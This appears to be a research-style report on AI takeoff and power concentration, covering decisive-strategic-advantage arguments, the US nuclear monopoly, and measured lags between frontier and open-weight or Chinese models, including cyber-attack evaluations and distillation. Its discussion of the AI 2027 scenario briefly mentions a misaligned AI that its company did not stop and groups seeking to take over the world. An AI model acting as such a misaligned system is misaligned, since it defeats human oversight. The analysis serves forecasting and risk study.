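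Kokotajlo's 2019 case for a decisive lead in a slow takeoff rests mostly on secrecy. Every project can use published ideas plus its own secret discoveries. The leader therefore only needs more private ideas than any single rival, even if the rest of the world combined innovates faster. Britain failed to keep its inventions secret during the Industrial Revolution because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise abroad, but Kokotajlo thinks one AI project would leak much less than a whole economy.

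Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo started from, objected that a company refusing to sell its technology would lose the revenue that pays for chips and other people's technology, and over time would fall behind companies that trade. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of world spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company. The objection applies less to a company that sells access to its AI without revealing how the AI works, as Google does with its search engine.

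Kokotajlo then found a different mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. He compares the rivals to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of their acceleration comes from a strong wind, representing published research, that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

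Suppose, as an invented example, that the world discovers 30 ideas a year and the leader has 90 private ones, a three-year lead. If research becomes ten times as fast, those 90 ideas are worth less than four months. Kokotajlo's historical argument requires the equivalent of a 30-year lead at the old pace, or about 900 ideas. If the leader makes 10% of all discoveries and its rivals publish everything, it adds 30 private ideas a year and needs 27 years to collect the remaining 810. If it makes 30% of all discoveries, it needs nine years.

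Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong and that widely distributed progress creates a strong automatic force against a decisive advantage. He still thought a company might get such an advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. On the numbers above, getting it would take nine years if progress were ten times the old pace and less than one year if it were a hundred times. His revised claim is therefore much easier to believe at the fast end of what he called a slow takeoff.

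A state is better placed than a company to run a secret project, because it can pay for the project out of taxes and doesn't need to sell anything. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, and he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. In that case the company wouldn't need a lead over other countries, because it would inherit whatever lead the government had.

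*The AI Takeoff Political Economy* describes how a state might hold a lead for years. Governments could ban the export of model weights, tighten existing limits on chip sales, and keep military systems for themselves. Leicht regards such restrictions as the current default for AGI developed in the United States or China. They would slow the spread of capabilities even if research moved gradually, a possibility left out when gradual progress is paired with wide diffusion.

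Concentrated power is the main danger when the leader has years to build its AI systems into the army, the police and the economy, and anyone who objects has no comparable system. Misalignment is less pressing if the leader uses that time for testing, and misuse by outsiders declines as long as access stays restricted. Accidents could become larger if so much depends on one flawed system.

A slow takeoff that gives one country time to dominate others also gives them a chance to prevent it. Leicht's examples of preventive attacks are Germany in 1914, which feared the growing Russian army, and Israel in 1967, which faced an Egyptian build-up. A threatened government might not understand what was happening in a takeoff of a few months until it was too late, but over ten years it would have plenty of time to notice and prepare an attack.

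When takeoff speed and concentration point to different risks, concentration is the better predictor. Slow takeoff alone suggests years of copying and therefore widespread misuse, but that forecast is wrong if one government controls the chips and keeps the weights secret.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. The breakthrough was sudden but the build-up afterwards was slow, so the period is a reasonable test of what a leader can do with a 49-month lead.

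The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into dominance, partly because it had too few weapons. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, when only about 30 of its bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by themselves force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, a winning attack would have taken longer to prepare than the 49 months the monopoly lasted, while the Soviet defence was largely in place from the start.

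American leaders also had little wish to use the lead in this way. The public wanted its soldiers home, and a preventive war would have killed millions of people in a country that had been an ally in 1945. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until inspections were running. In 1948 the Soviets blockaded West Berlin despite the American nuclear monopoly, and the United States responded with an airlift.

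The Soviet test of 29 August 1949 ended the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, and that the rest of their timetable depended on getting uranium and building reactors. That summer the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so it overestimated the American lead by almost four years.

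This is evidence against assuming that a long monopoly leads to domination, but it is less clear how far it applies to AI. AI systems could improve their successors and speed up the manufacture of weapons, which atomic bombs couldn't do. A government with much better AI could also sabotage its rivals' computers or manipulate their politics without having to openly kill enormous numbers of people, which was the only military use of a bomb. These differences make domination easier with AI than with bombs.

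The Soviet Union had the stolen design for an atomic bomb but still needed years to produce plutonium, whereas stolen AI weights are a finished system. An AI monopoly might therefore end sooner than the American nuclear monopoly did, though it might also be more dangerous while it lasted. Because bombs have no goals, the comparison doesn't help assess the risk of misalignment.

### Leads that change hands and other gaps in the table

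The number of leaders depends on whether we count companies or countries. In *AI 2027*, American companies together have 70% of the world's computing power in August 2027, so the United States is a clear leader even though several of those companies are competing. A race between companies can therefore push all of them to neglect safety while other governments fear American domination, and one row of the table cannot show both risks.

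The table also leaves out the diffusion lag. Three laboratories at the frontier could all keep their weights private for years, or one could publish its own within a week. If one did, misuse might become the leading source of risk even in a fast takeoff. In the scenario, the American government thinks terrorists who obtained the weights of the model that OpenBrain's evaluators tested would have a significant chance of destroying civilization.

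Speed is also not always fixed in advance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, in which companies in several countries would develop AI together at a safe pace. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says this could spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The proposal would move the world from a fast takeoff to a slow one without creating a single leader.

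A company can also lose its lead in the middle of a takeoff. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, with a safer model that speeds it up only 20-fold. By December 2027, DeepCent has caught up. The American president has by then used emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. By February, OpenBrain's systems speed up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's.

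Within five months the frontier went from a leader with a close rival to a tie and back, while the takeoff stayed fast throughout. The main danger also changed. In September it was a misaligned AI that the company did not want to stop. By November it was a small group of executives and officials who controlled half the world's AI computing power, some of whom were fantasizing about taking over the world.

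## How far behind the frontier are rivals and open models?

*AI 2027* places the fictional company DeepCent two months behind its rival OpenBrain. Testers estimate the gaps between real companies from their models' scores on exam questions, programming tasks and simulated cyberattacks. Published figures for 2026 put the best open-weight and Chinese models two to nine months behind the best American ones, though most independent testers estimate four to eight. The leading American laboratories are much closer to one another.

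### Eight points or four months

The most detailed estimates of the open-weight lag use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated that the average lag for the year so far was four months, or eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

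To get the figure in months, Epoch takes the highest-scoring open-weight model on each day of the period and finds the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled test results. It counts an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model can count as having caught up even if it scores lower in 94% of them.

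The figure in points makes no such allowance. It is the plain difference between the two best scores on each day, averaged over the period, and so the two figures don't match. If the frontier gains 15 points a year, eight points take

8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months,

which is well over four. Epoch reports that its own estimate would grow to six months if the open model had to have the higher score, so the tie rule accounts for nearly all of the difference. The rate of progress is uncertain too. In Epoch's table the top score rose from 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a gain of about 12 points, and at that pace eight points take eight months.

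Six months is the better single guess for how far open models lag behind the frontier. A cautious defender might still plan for a lag of four months, since that is roughly the earliest an open model could plausibly catch up.

The tie rule probably also explains most of the difference between two of Epoch AI's results. In a separate comparison of countries, with data up to about December 2025, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The open-weight lag was only three months over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The comparison of countries treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point. The open-weight comparison uses a significance test, which counts much larger deficits as ties because the uncertainty on a typical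 score is several points. Open models from America and Europe, which count towards the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one, would explain some of the remaining difference. The shorter open-weight lag is therefore weak evidence that open models are ahead of Chinese ones.

### When the clock starts

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag for the same spring. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

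Some of the gap between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight comes from the choice of starting date. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and Epoch scores it at 149.9, practically the same as GPT-5's 150.0. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, on 7 August 2025, but no clearly better model appeared until Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Epoch counts from when the frontier passes the follower's level, so under the one-point rule GLM-5.1 is less than five months behind, but it is eight months behind if we count from GPT-5's release.

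Eight months is the right figure for the adaptation buffer in this case, because people who wanted to prepare for the spread of GPT-5's abilities could have started in August. Epoch's count is better for judging how far behind the frontier Z.ai was in April.

Uneven release dates add more noise. Every day without a new open model adds a day to the lag, and each release then cuts it suddenly. On Epoch's scores, the best open model was 9.5 points behind on 6 April 2026. GLM-5.1 cut the gap to 7.8 the next day and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 cut it to 6.1 on 20 April, but GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to 7.8 three days later. An analyst could have correctly reported any of these gaps that month. Comparisons like CAISI's usually take place soon after a follower's release, when the follower looks best, whereas Epoch's average includes the time between releases.

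### Whose tests?

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI used a different set of tests and estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI's scale works much like the ECI, but it rates the difficulty of each task separately and has no slopes. A model with capability *θ*ᵢ solves a task of difficulty *δ*ⱼ with probability

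*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)).

CAISI scales its capability scores so that each extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each plus or minus 28. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The size of the gap varies enormously between tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
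|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing bugs, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs, private test (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles, semi-private test (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |

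V4 Pro is seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and 34 points behind on the private one. One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, deliberately or by training on material that contains the answers. Epoch likewise notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers pursue public scores more aggressively.

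Tuning to public tests can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro does badly on the hacking challenges, which are also public. PortBench also requires a different kind of work from fixing a reported bug. Even Opus 4.6 fails often on the three tests with large gaps, while in contest mathematics every model is close to full marks, so no gap could show. A fair test of tuning would need a private version of a public exam, with questions of the same kind and difficulty.

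The pattern recurred with the next leading open model, GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it at most two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On PortBench, a hard private test, it scored 42% (±4.5 points), no better than V4 Pro in April, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Mythos Preview 80%. An open model can evidently narrow its average lag by two months without measurably improving on such a test.

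CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also sets the rules on chip exports to China, so some readers may distrust its choice of tests. But it committed to those tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind the frontier deserves much more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two months.

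### A gap of 3% or 28%

The most striking claim that China has caught up comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Its analyst Robert Lea reported on 5 October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure comes from LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4.

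Seven weeks later, another ranking looked very different. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the gap at 28%.

A percentage gap in test scores is a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time. Suppose two models stay one unit of *θ* apart in CAISI's formula. On hard tasks the leader might solve 50% and the follower 27%, and on easier ones 95% and 88%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 7 although neither model has gained on the other. LiveBench's leaders now score high enough for this to matter, so some of the fall from 15% to 3% could come from the test getting too easy. The October gap looks larger when measured in errors, since V4.1 Flash lost 18.9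 points, about 14% more than the leader's 16.6. The ranking was also less even than the top scores, with V4.1 Flash sixth and only three Chinese models in the top 15.

Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The 18-point gap therefore reflects both a real difference between the models and the change in method. To convert either ranking into a lag in months, we would need to know when earlier American models reached 81.1 or 47 on the same version of the test.

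### Cyber skills

The lag in a specific dangerous skill is a better guide to misuse risk than the lag in average capability. Most careful measurements cover cyberattacks. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On one range, The Last Ones, the attack has 32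 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

The lag of four to seven months is for the best open model. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the cyber range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier, so DeepSeek's lag on the range was more than seven months. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also did little to get the best out of the open models, so an attacker who tried harder might find them somewhat closer to the frontier.

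AISI's estimate compares open models up to GLM-5.2 with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that the shorter lag doesn't predict how quickly open models will repeat those jumps.

Kimi K3 gave an early indication in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put it only four to five months behind overall, looking backward. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the leading American models in cyber skills but did not give a lag in months. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never achieved arbitrary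 code execution, the final stage and the one attackers most want, in which they can run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, a difference that is hidden by a score that gives credit for partial progress.

Averages can also understate a model's capabilities. K3 completed the entire attack on The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. If each run has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. One success in ten is weak evidence, consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures. Still, a model can succeed for the first time well before its average matches the leader's. Anyone measuring the spread of a dangerous capability should decide in advance whether a single success is enough to count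 or whether the model must succeed reliably.

The newest estimate of the cyber lag is slightly longer than AISI's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on a cyber version of the ECI. The two estimates overlap and use different tests, so they don't establish that the lag grew over the summer. The same list reports a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, where the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Finding nearly the same lag on two such different skills is some evidence that six or seven months is typical and not the result of one unusual test.

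### The record of catch-ups

The table lists individual lags, each measured from the earlier model's release to the release of the model that matched it. The index scores come from Epoch's tables, the comparison of GPT-5.2 with GLM-5.2 from CAISI, and the cyber comparisons from AISI.

| Earlier model | Released | Matched by | Released | Time | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Almost 12 months | ECI |
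| GPT-4 | March 2023 | First Chinese model to pass it | May 2024 | 14 months | ECI |
| o1 | December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 6 weeks | ECI, within the error |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months | ECI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5 months | ECI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Almost 7 months | Network attack |
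| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI's overall suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 months | Short cyber tasks |

OpenAI had the longest clear lead of the period. For almost a year after GPT-4 came out, no other company had a better model, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only about a point, well within the margin of error. In practice, OpenAI's lead was longer than the table suggests, because it had released improved versions of GPT-4 in the meantime.

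DeepSeek-R1 convinced many people that the American lead had gone. OpenAI had introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, six weeks after o1's full release. On Epoch's scores, R1 was a point or more below o1, close enough to be a statistical tie. Measured from the preview, when the world first learned that such models worked, DeepSeek took four months, which is still fast but much less startling.

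China's next catch-up took far longer. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and when Epoch compared the two countries around the end of the year, no Chinese model had passed it. Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. Someone extrapolating from R1 in early 2025 would have expected a Chinese model to match o3 by the summer. Forecasts should therefore not rest on a single catch-up, and R1's speed looks like the exception in this record.

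The two rows for Claude Opus 4.5 show that the lag behind a single model depends on the measure. Kimi K2.6 overtook it on the general index in five months, but an open model took almost seven to match it in a long network attack. The five-month figure also slightly understates Moonshot's lag behind the frontier, because Opus 4.5 was never first on the index. Gemini 3 Pro had come out six days earlier and scored more than three points higher.

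American rivals have sometimes caught up much faster than any of these. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April. AISI singled out both for the size of their jump in cyber skills. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. CAISI's results suggest that Mythos Preview kept an advantage on ExploitBench, where it scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41%, but GPT-5.5 led on the hacking challenges, 71% to 66%. Depending on the test, Anthropic's lead in cyber skills lasted a few weeks at most or somewhat longer.

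In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach a given level of frontier performance within a year.

### Who leads among American laboratories?

Every model at the top of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, but the leading company changed four times between November 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI had held first place with GPT-5 since August 2025. Google took it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and kept it for 23 days, until OpenAI took it back with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. OpenAI then led for 70 days, until Google regained first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. OpenAI returned to the top 14 days later, on 5 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro.

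Anthropic nearly took the lead on 5 February, when it released Opus 4.6, which scores a point higher than GPT-5.2 Pro. But OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day, and it scores slightly higher than Opus 4.6.

Most of these leads are too small to mean much, because the scores are uncertain by several points. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous leader by about three points, and each later leader beat the one before it by about one point or less. It would be as accurate to say that nobody had a clear lead in these months. OpenAI was still first when Epoch's data ended in May, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. By late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic was first on the Artificial Analysis index, with OpenAI, Google and Meta between it and the best Chinese model.

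In 2025 and 2026, the leading American company's public models were weeks ahead of its American rivals' public models, and open-weight models were about half a year behind the frontier.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All these figures rely on release dates, but laboratories have their models before they release them. Epoch AI says its estimate of the lag may be too short, partly because closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

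If the holding time is known, it can be added to the measured lag. If an open model matches a closed one *R* months after the closed model's release, and the closed model had existed for *h* months before that, the capability took *R* + *h* months to reach the public. With a holding time of about six weeks, as for Mythos Preview, a measured lag of six and a half months becomes a true lag of about eight months.

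The distance between two laboratories needs a different correction, because the follower also holds its models for a while. If the follower's holding time is *k*, the gap is

*R* + *h* − *k* months.

The gap between laboratories, measured by release dates, needs no correction if both hold their finished models equally long before release. Chinese companies may well release sooner after training than American ones, which would make the measured gap too small. Nobody can say by how much without knowing when training ended. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights 11 days later, but outsiders don't know how long the model had existed before the announcement.

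The same uncertainty affects the leads among American companies. Google's 14 days in first place might mean that it had the best model for those 14 days, or that a rival had a better model ready but was still testing it. These tables also would not show a much stronger model that the leader never released.

### Is the gap widening?

The gap mostly narrowed up to the summer of 2026. On CAISI's suite, V4 Pro was 8 months behind in April and GLM-5.2 was 6 months behind in June. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on outside data, reports that the gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years to 4–8 months. Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag, by contrast, grew from 3 months to 4, but the gap in points grew only from about 7 to 8, and the confidence interval for 2026 includes 7.

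The autumn figures are less favourable to the followers. Epoch finds a gap of six to seven months on cyber tasks, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. The newest figure, an 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, looks as if China has fallen much further behind, especially so soon after the 3% gap on LiveBench.

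Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and argues that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation will slow Chinese companies. The causes are plausible, but this is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured a nine-month gap. Tom's Hardware also describes Epoch's comparison with GLM-5.3 as a gap in overall intelligence, although Epoch's published finding is about cyber skills.

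The gap may well have widened since September, but these figures don't establish it. Artificial Analysis changed its tests just before the latest reading, and Anthropic had released a new model. Scores for older American models on the revised index would show when those models reached 47 points, and so how far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro is. Without those scores, the best estimate for late 2026 is that open models trail the closed frontier by six to seven months if measured from release to release, or roughly eight months if measured from when the capability first exists.

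## How do followers catch up?

The companies that trail the frontier by about half a year have far fewer chips than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Models generally improve with more computing power, so a gap this large should leave the followers further behind than they are. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho looks at how they might make up the difference. The main test of a method is whether it helps laboratories with little computing power more than those with a lot. A new algorithm that makes everyone's training twice as efficient, for example, leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged.

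### Cheaper training

A follower can reach any fixed level of capability by waiting, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that is right 93% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for that accuracy every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 each year, close to the yearly factor of 3.8 in the ImageNet prices.

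Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money spent on training, *f*ₕ converts money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Both functions improve over time. As a result, a given performance costs less each year, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

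Suppose that training costs fall by a factor of four each year and that three developers have fixed budgets. A large laboratory has $1 billion, a company has a sixteenth of that, and a university group has about a thousandth. In 2026, a dangerous capability, X, first becomes possible for $1 billion.

| Year | Cost of training a model with X | Who can afford it | What the laboratory's model would have cost in 2026 |
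|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion | The laboratory | $1 billion |
| 2028 | $62.5 million | The laboratory and the company | $16 billion |
| 2031 | About $1 million | All three | About $1 trillion |

The company gets X two years late and the university group five years late, but neither gets any closer to the laboratory, whose own model improves all the time. In general, if the leader has *R* times the follower's computing power and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the follower is

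ln *R* / ln *g* years

behind. The access effect matters most for misuse, since X is just as dangerous in 2031 even though the laboratory has something far better by then. The laboratory's better model helps only if it can protect people from X. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model might find the flaws before weaker models exploit them, but they are less hopeful about biology.

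The follower does catch up if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then the best-funded laboratory has had almost nothing left to gain. Whether AI in general has ceilings like this depends on what one measures, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show. They compare a cheap model with a frontier model. The cheap model's effective computing power (raw computation multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows by a factor of *a* each year, while the frontier model's grows by a larger factor *b*, because its developer also spends more each year. They call a performance measure *P* "meek" if the gap between the two models eventually vanishes, so that

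*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

for any starting amount *C*₀, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit is meek. One without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, assuming that its growth is reasonably regular. That is very slow indeed, since raising *C* from a million to a trillion increases log log *C* by only 0.69.

Suppose a cheap model fails 10% of its tasks and a frontier model fails 1%. A few years later, the cheap model fails 1% and the frontier model fails 0.01%. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from nine percentage points to about one, so by this measure the cheap model has nearly caught up. But it now fails a hundred times as often as the frontier model, up from ten times. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one software engineer who checks an AI's work every few hours, and another who wants it to work alone for as long as possible.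 The first will eventually see little reason to pay for the best model, but the second will always have reason to.

The same distinction applies to dangerous uses. A terrorist who wants correct instructions for making one known virus needs a model with only a fixed level of skill, which cheap models will eventually reach. A hacker facing defenders with better AI needs to keep up with them, so the gap between their models continues to matter. These two cases need separate forecasts of how fast capabilities spread.

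### New ideas and copied ones

A company with few chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek devised a widely noticed method that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and another that reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan described efficiency as a major focus of Chinese laboratories, partly because they lack computing power and capital. Ho adds that a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

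But Ho thinks the richer laboratories probably still innovate faster. Laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, so those with more of it can test more ideas. Some inventions, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, also save more computing power at larger scales. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the modern Transformer-based language model, the laws relating computing power to performance, and the first reasoning models. Original research is the only method Ho considers that could take a follower directly into first place, but on this evidence it is more likely to widen the gap than close it.

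Copying the leader's methods is more promising. Researchers talk to each other, change jobs and reconstruct methods from whatever a company publishes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that. Just knowing that a method works helps, because a laboratory can then commit staff and chips to it with little fear of wasting them.

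Copying the leader takes time. Ho points out that even if a follower understood a new method on the day the leader released its model, it would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also copy followers, particularly those that publish their work. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that there is much they can't learn by copying. Leaders have also become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Copying probably favours followers slightly, since the leader has more secrets worth learning, but it is unlikely to make up for having a tenth as many chips.

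### Distillation

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it many questions and records its answers and any visible reasoning. The developer then removes the bad answers and trains a second model (the student) to reproduce the rest. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as a cheap way to transfer skills from large models to small ones with little loss of performance. Companies often distil their own models. Distillation becomes adversarial when the teacher's owner forbids it, although CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses that term only for unauthorised copying from American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary.

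Chinese researchers have described the process in their own papers. In a study from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. The team used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. According to a former Alibaba engineer cited in Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, a developer pays for the answer to a hard problem once and can then use it in any number of training runs.

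Distillation favours followers because the leader has no better model to learn from. The leader has to improve its own model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American companies now use over half of their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can train its model on the successful attempts without having to run the failed ones.

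DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5 to test how much of its capability would transfer. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
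| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

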